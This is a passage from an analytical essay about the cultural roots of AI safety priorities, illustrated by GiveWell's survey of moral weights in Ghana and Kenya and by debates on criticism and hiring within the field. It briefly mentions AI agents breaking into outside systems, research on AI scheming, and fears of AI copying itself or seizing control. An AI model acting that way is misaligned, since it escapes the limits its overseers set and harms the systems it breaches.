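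Commercial interest explains the risks that the safety frameworks leave out better than the risks they include. Cohere's framework does include discrimination, and Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which have to obey discrimination law. But Yudkowsky's institute was already worried about superhuman AI in the early 2000s, when nobody had such a product to sell.

Acting on the worry can also put a company at a disadvantage. After AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules and added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also paused training and testing of its most capable models. In November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligence and gave the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason, according to Anews'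 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A sceptic can fairly say that such limits would also slow OpenAI's rivals, but a commercial explanation that fits both pausing and racing is hard to test.

National security explains the focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks well, since defence ministries worried about both long before effective altruism existed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could make that choice without any view about the distant future. Security is a weaker explanation for research on whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, since most of that work began outside governments.

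Much of the published safety research seems to be whatever is easiest to do with a model and a computer. In Silva and Oduro's count, three topics make up 72% of safety papers: interpretability, training models to behave as intended, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automatic metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and about 1% study people, compared with 11% of ethics papers. A doctoral student can finish an interpretability project in a few months but can't easily test whether a superhuman system would seize power, which may be why so few of the papers were mainly about such dangers.

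This explains well what conferences accept, but not the whole field. Companies, government institutes and small non-profits publish many of their studies of dangerous capabilities as reports, which Silva and Oduro didn't count. Some researchers also choose interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive AI one day. An assumption about existential risk may motivate them even when their topic is convenient.

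People outside the subculture have reached similar concerns. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people (*Contesting AI Safety*, Tech Policy Press). In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has close ties to effective altruism, and most of the people it invited didn't answer, but it selected them for their AI publications rather than for any connection to the movement.

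Scientists and governments also widened the agenda when they became involved. The International AI Safety Report began as a government project chaired by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition has sections on bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, so it seems unfair of Roytburg and Miller to cite it as an example of a report that largely neglects bias.

The order of events favours the cultural explanation for how the field began. Effective altruists and rationalists worked on AI risk and paid for research when it offered companies little profit and governments showed little interest. Their assumptions explain much less about today's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, which companies, security agencies and lawmakers would probably want anyway. But the law isn't fully independent of the movement. The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, and its sister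 organisation co-sponsored the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state senator who wrote that bill also wrote the narrower law that followed.

### Agendas set elsewhere

The first of the international AI summits, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, concentrated on the most capable models. Its declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so concern about catastrophe was already official policy outside the West, at least on paper.

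India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The organisers arranged it around people, planet and progress, and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and others covered subjects including skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power. A government that expects AI to bring medical advice to villages without a doctor has good reason to consider access to the technology as well as the risk of losing control of it.

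This difference is weaker evidence of a cultural divide than it looks. France had already moved the agenda towards investment and public benefit at the Paris summit in 2025, where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. India also wanted data centres and influence, just as Britain had wanted to lead on regulation. If such interests explain part of the British emphasis, they explain part of India's too.

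Surveys show that people in richer countries are often more worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

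South Korea is rich, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. More importantly, neither question was about extinction. An American who worries about losing her job and one who worries about an AI takeover give Pew the same answer. A Kenyan who trusts a translation app may still want governments to stop anyone from building a machine that nobody can control. The surveys provide some evidence that general unease about AI is stronger in the West, but little evidence about the fear of extinction that motivates AI safety.

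Researchers in Africa and China do work on that fear. The ILINA Program in Nairobi studies extreme risks from AI and trains African researchers. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, advises on the safety of advanced systems, and in 2025 it helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for managing the risks of such systems. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio and other Western researchers in calling for red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

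These people make it hard to call the concern simply Western, but their views aren't entirely independent. ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, has worked with existential-risk researchers in Cambridge, and a Californian organisation with effective altruist funding helped to convene the scientists in Beijing. When an idea spreads through one network, people on three continents can come to agree with it without any of them having reached it independently. Yao's concern is better evidence than a new recruit's, because he won computing's highest award in 2000, could judge the technical argument for himself and didn't need the network's money or approval.

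Chinese officials have also combined subjects that Western researchers tend to separate. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. It also warns that AI could worsen social discrimination, and it lists both dangers under ethics.

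## How a community can find its own assumptions

A group usually tests its beliefs with standards it already holds, so a standard that everyone in the group shares tends to pass. Suppose a foundation ranks projects by expected value and wonders whether it should. Its staff would naturally estimate how much good each method of choosing projects does per dollar. Expected value would probably come out ahead, because the comparison is itself an expected value calculation. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the assumption, since the arithmetic may well be right.

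### Longino and Harding

The American philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity belongs to communities rather than individuals. Evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions, and someone who shares an assumption has trouble noticing it. One of her examples is early humans' chipped stones. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while others who thought women's gathering mattered more took them for tools to dig up and prepare plants. The stones alone couldn't show which interpretation was right, and the hunting interpretation looked like plain observation until somebody offered another.

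Longino therefore asks a community to have public places for criticism, and to give critics a hearing based on their competence rather than their power. Members and critics also need some shared standards. Most importantly, the community's beliefs have to change over time in response to criticism, which she calls uptake, so a forum full of objections that nobody acts on isn't enough.

The main objection to Longino's account is that it doesn't settle which critics deserve an answer. Tobacco companies paid scientists to prolong disagreement about smoking. Longino can reply that such critics ignore the answers they get and break standards they claim to accept. But this reply also makes it harder for an honest critic who rejects a shared standard to get an answer, and a community looking for its own assumptions needs that critic most. Longino's best response is that people can use one standard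 to criticise another. An effective altruist who cares about honesty, for example, has a reason to object to false precision.

Sandra Harding, another American philosopher, proposed in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that researchers start from the lives of people who are affected by an institution but have little say in it. Those people have to know things that the people in charge can ignore. The Māori families who went hungry in New Zealand's lockdown rather than be seen at a food bank knew why they stayed away, which no manager could have learned by counting visitors.

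Critics object that affected people disagree with each other and can be wrong. Losing a child to malaria doesn't make a mother an expert on insecticide. Harding agrees, and says that researchers should take their questions from the lives of affected people without accepting every answer those people give. But then somebody has to decide which answers to accept, and will bring her own standards to the decision. In AI safety it is also unclear whose lives to start from, because a catastrophe would affect everyone and nobody can interview people who don't exist yet.

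### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell has tried something close to Harding's proposal. It used to take the median of its staff's moral weights. GiveWell reports in *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) that it knew of no study that had directly asked people in sub-Saharan Africa how they would trade money against the risk of death, so it paid IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation, to ask them.

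Between May and September 2019, IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 very poor people in four regions of Ghana and Kenya. The average respondent lived on about $297 a year. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, IDinsight chose people who resembled the recipients of GiveWell's top charities but were not recipients themselves.

One set of questions was about personal risk:

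1. The surveyor asked respondents to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a vaccine or medicine that would lower this to 15.
2. Respondents said how much they would pay for it, in instalments, for themselves or for their child. The averages were $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older.
3. If 200 people each reduce their risk by 5 in 1,000, one fewer of them should die. Multiplying by 200 therefore gives the value of averting one death, about $40,800 for a young child and $33,800 for an older person.
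4. Doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year costs about $286. Dividing by that figure gives moral weights of 143 and 118.

In the other main set, respondents chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme might save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while another might save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families. A respondent who picks the second thinks five more cash transfers are worth more than one more child's life. Surveyors also asked respondents to choose between saving different numbers of people at different ages.

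The table shows how many one-year doublings of one person's consumption count as much as averting one death.

| Source of the weights | Child under 5 | Person aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | About 48 | 85 |
| Survey: paying to reduce risk | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing for the community | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 | 117 | 83 |

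Respondents valued averting a death much more than GiveWell's staff did, and they gave the highest priority to young children, while the staff had given it to older people. GiveWell had thought recipients might prefer to save adults because adults earn money and care for others. The staff could not have corrected that guess by examining their own values.

The exact weights are much less reliable than the order. Only 34% of respondents understood on their first try that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot, people offered a vaccine that was 30 times as effective would pay only about twice as much for it. If IDinsight had asked about the larger reduction in risk, its method would have produced a value of life about 15 times lower. Studies in rich countries often have the same problem. But the preference for saving young children appeared whichever way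 IDinsight asked.

### Respondents who refused to trade

When choosing for their community, 38% of respondents always picked the programme that saved one more child, even when the alternative was 10,000 cash transfers of $1,000 each. Another 8% always picked the cash. The remaining 54% switched at some point, about half of them at $30,000 or less.

Alice Redfern, a manager at IDinsight, described the refusers' reasons in a talk to effective altruists. Many said that any child might grow up to lead or enrich the whole community. Others said, sometimes for religious reasons, that nobody can compare a life with money. One person in Kenya's Migori County would have spent all the money on one sick child rather than give cash to everyone in the country.

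IDinsight also needed a number from the people who refused, so it used their answers to three randomly chosen trades. This limited how highly any of them could value a life. Redfern estimated that taking the refusals literally would have made the result about 50 times higher.

The two countries show how much this matters. In Ghana, 52% of respondents always chose to save lives, and the implied value of a life was about $201,000. In Kenya, 24% did, and the value was about $14,500. Both values have enormous margins of error. Dividing them by $286 gives moral weights of roughly 700 and 51. In the earlier bed-net example, where averting one death cost $5,000, the nets would do 47 times as much good as GiveWell's benchmark with the Ghanaian weight and 3.4 times as much with the Kenyan one. GiveWell's bar is 6 times the benchmark, so the nets would pass easily with the Ghanaian weight and fail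 with the Kenyan one.

GiveWell suspects that some people refused because they didn't want to seem callous. It points out that poor families often spend little on preventive medicine, which suggests they trade health against other things. This is a fair point about how families spend their own money, but a father can accept a small risk to pay school fees and still think that a rich foreigner should save a dying child before handing out cash.

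The refusals also recurred in 2025, when IDinsight ran new pilots in Kenya and India that gave people more time to think and rewarded careful answers. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said no number of cash transfers would change their minds. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to trade. The pilots were small, but politeness alone seems a less likely explanation for the refusals than it did before.

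### What the questions took for granted

The survey's designers had assumed that lives and income belong on one scale. They could recognise this assumption because they had also asked people to explain their choices. From the choices alone, they could not have distinguished someone who thinks no amount of money can equal a life from someone who would accept $11 million for one.

Respondents couldn't question some other assumptions. GiveWell had chosen the outcomes, so nobody could answer that the community most needed a road or an honest local official. Respondents could say which programme they preferred but not who should decide. The families in the questions were also anonymous, so respondents couldn't express duties to particular relatives or neighbours.

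The answers also depended on which idea of welfare the questions used. For *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019), IDinsight asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.8. People with twice the consumption placed themselves 0.4 steps higher, and people with a health condition 0.3 steps lower. When respondents described the steps, they talked mostly about money and possessions. IDinsight concluded that income mattered more to people's well-being than their stated preferences suggested. A funder who equates welfare with life satisfaction would therefore move towards cash, while one who equates it with satisfied preferences would move towards saving lives, and both could cite the respondents' answers in support.

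IDinsight now recommends exercises in which people deliberate together. A group might question the options it is given, which a person answering a surveyor alone is unlikely to do. But a few confident speakers could dominate the discussion.

Funders can't always adopt recipients' views either. When a listener asked Redfern what to do if respondents valued men's lives above women's, she agreed that deference needs a limit. She added that richer people tend to give higher values, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that charities should save the rich first. GiveWell has to use its own moral judgement to set that limit, which is the problem Harding's critics describe.

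### What GiveWell did with the answers

In November 2019 GiveWell set both weights at 100, which roughly doubled the value it placed on saving a young child. It attributed the change to the survey and to other arguments for giving health more weight. Rosenberg and Hollander (2019) announced the change on GiveWell's blog and said it had no major effect on that year's recommended funding.

A year later GiveWell changed how it weighted deaths at different ages. It gave 60% of the weight to answers from about 70 of its largest donors, 30% to years of life lost, and 10% to the views of one staff member, who represented the rest of the staff (GiveWell 2020). Years of life lost is a standard health measure that GiveWell also used as a substitute for the recipients' survey, so the recipients' own answers about age didn't enter the calculation directly. The survey had a more lasting effect on how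 GiveWell weighed saving lives against raising incomes, which it left almost unchanged.

GiveWell's reasons were mostly practical. The survey did not cover newborns, and its results for individual ages were erratic. Respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far above six- or nine-year-olds, probably because few people had answered questions about each age. GiveWell also said that an extremely high value on life is "not helpful for resource allocation".

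The last reason is the weakest. GiveWell has a limited budget and must limit what it spends on each life, but it set the refusers' answer aside because it didn't fit a common scale, and they were disputing the idea of such a scale. GiveWell could have published a second set of recommendations for people who put saving lives first. It suggested something similar for programmes that save newborns, reserving some money for "other reasonable moral weights".

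IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* is more positive, crediting the survey with moving money towards health charities and suggesting that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations. IDinsight conducted the survey and would like to do more such work, so GiveWell's less flattering account of 2019 is better evidence. "Democratic" is also too strong, because the funder chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

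### What other methods can and cannot expose

The easiest method is to change one premise in a model and recalculate. The calculation of what $1 billion of safety spending might buy did this, and showed how little the case for AI safety depends on future people. Anyone with a copy of the model can use this method, but it only tests premises that somebody has already identified. For example, GiveWell's model includes a number for the value of a child's life, but no input for who should decide that value.

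Contests bring in people who may notice what a model leaves out. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their movement and received 341 entries. The two top prizes went to a critique of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness modelling and a review of an influential model for forecasting advanced AI, while some smaller prizes went to broader essays. Judges reward only criticism they recognise as good, so entrants who share the judges' standards have an advantage.

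Another approach is to have people who disagree work out why. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that after weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap, but expected one of the best candidates to narrow it by only about one percentage point.

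The project made it harder to believe that either side had simply not heard the other's arguments. It also showed how much the answers depend on the question. When the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the two sides' medians were 40% and 30%. But because everyone who took part was willing to estimate such probabilities, their discussion could not test the assumption that these numbers mean something, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

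Bostrom and Ord proposed a moral parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the person's credence in it, and imaginary delegates bargain over what to do. If a grant-maker gives 60 of 100 seats to the total view and 15 to a theory based on Ubuntu, the Ubuntu delegates might give up most of the budget in return for a rule against breaking up communities. This helps people notice what matters most under a minority view. But a theory nobody has thought of gets no seats, and an effective altruist who plays the Ubuntu delegate may represent the theory badly. Some people also reject bargaining, as the villagers might if the delegates started trading away their forest.

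Ethnographers such as Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues are better placed to notice what members never think to mention, including objections that never come up. But they can't tell whether an objection is correct from the fact that nobody raises it, and they bring assumptions from their own fields.

Recruits from other traditions can raise such objections in ordinary meetings, before decisions are final, and can keep doing so for years. Whether they do depends on how an organisation chooses them. A Kenyan philosopher hired because she already agrees with her interviewers will bring fewer objections than her background suggests.

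### Hiring for shared values

In 2020, before she wrote *Democratising Risk* with Luke Kemp, Carla Zoe Cremer argued that effective altruists put too much weight on being "value-aligned". They like to work with people who share their values and outlook because agreement saves time. Cremer found that leading organisations used the term often but had no clear public definition of it. She distinguished assumptions that people don't know they hold from assumptions they know to be optional but have never examined. She thought hiring for agreement protects both kinds, roughly as follows:

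1. Leaders hire and fund people who think as they do.
2. Members admire the leaders' intelligence and defer to them.
3. Someone puzzled by a leader's decision can't tell whether she disagrees or has failed to understand it, so she risks looking slow if she speaks up.
4. People who feel out of place leave or never join.
5. Those who remain take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

Small disagreements are still welcome, and Cremer thought they reassure everyone that criticism is working. This fits Longino's view that a community needs more than a place to publish objections.

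Cremer's evidence was mostly her own experience between 2015 and 2020. Other members had told her that they shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She said she didn't know how common this was, and asked for data on how much members agree. When *Democratising Risk* came out in 2021, she and Kemp reported that some colleagues had worried that publishing it would cost them funding, while others had supported them. This fits her argument but isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same critic.

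Defenders reply that a small field needs shared premises. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed that scientists make detailed progress when they stop arguing about fundamentals. Researchers who must defend the importance of AI risk at every meeting will get little research done. One reader of Cremer's essay thought a community should start homogeneous and open up as it grows. Another compared effective altruists to an interest group that speaks for future people, which needn't be as diverse as a body that governs everyone.

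These are good arguments for the AI safety field of 2010, but the field is much larger now, and some of its members help decide what companies and governments do. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. An interest group whose members also write the rules needs more outside criticism than one that only lobbies. Colleagues can also work on the same research question without agreeing about population ethics.

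### The distance from universities

AI safety researchers could get some of that criticism from universities, but many work elsewhere. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a field in which researchers often share offices, houses and partners, and depend on a few funders. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

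The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the established literature. Other researchers compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language experiments of the 1970s. They argue that in both cases a close-knit group was inclined to read too much into what its subjects did.

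Researchers have good reasons to avoid peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewing in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them. Most academics also dismissed alignment as a fringe subject until recently, so waiting for their approval would have made the community start much later.

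Academic reviewers have assumptions too, including that speculation about future systems isn't serious work. But they are good at catching weak statistics and reinvented methods. Even their least welcome question, why anyone should care about this problem, could be useful, because researchers who answer it have to state premises about probability and value that their colleagues would not have questioned.

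*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes borrowing checks from several other fields and sets out eight duties for alignment researchers. They would state their hypotheses in advance, as medical researchers do in clinical trials, and disclose funding and failed experiments. Before anyone relied on a major safety claim, an independent team would try to disprove it. Researchers would also keep a running list of what they don't know and label conjecture as conjecture.

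The proposal comes with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantially, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. The proposal's author coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Still, the pilot suggests that alignment researchers are much more likely to discuss the limitations of their work than to have others check it.

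These rules would help most with errors within a study. A hostile replicator can show that a test for deception doesn't detect deception, but has no particular reason to ask whether the money would be better spent studying discrimination. The proposal also starts from the premise that alignment research exists to prevent catastrophic failures. Critics who dispute that priority would need a say earlier, when funders decide what to study.

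### Whether criticism changes decisions

By Longino's standard, the evidence that a community has taken criticism seriously is a belief or decision that changed because of it. Effective altruists can fairly say that few movements publish so much criticism of themselves or award prizes for it. Cremer's essay appeared on their own forum, where several readers agreed with much of it. But prizes and sympathetic comments show only that people read the criticism.

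The clearest cases are corrections to a model. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell had overlooked signs that the income gains from deworming fade over time. GiveWell accepted the point, said it would probably change some recommendations at least slightly, and paid the institute $20,000. The survey in Ghana and Kenya changed the moral weights but had little immediate effect on grants.

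It is harder to find a case in which critics persuaded a major funder to drop a basic premise, such as the common scale for lives and income. Funders may resist criticism of that kind, or such criticism may be harder to verify and more often wrong. A list of changed decisions can't distinguish between these explanations, because a sensible funder and a stubborn one would both reject a bad objection.

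A funder can make the difference easier to see by recording in advance what it expects to learn. GiveWell did this in January 2025, when it granted IDinsight about $299,000 for the new pilots and a review of other research. At the time, it valued averting a young child's death at 116 doublings of consumption. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) gave a 5% chance that the review would move this ratio by more than half, a 70% chance that GiveWell would fund another full survey, and a 15% chance that such a survey would move the ratio that far.

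Together, the last two forecasts imply about a 10% chance of a large change in the ratio through a new survey. GiveWell directed $397 million in 2024, so even that chance could easily justify the grant. IDinsight says GiveWell is now preparing to collect more data. An AI safety funder could use the same method when it commissions outside critics, by writing down beforehand which grants it would stop making if the critics turned out to be right.
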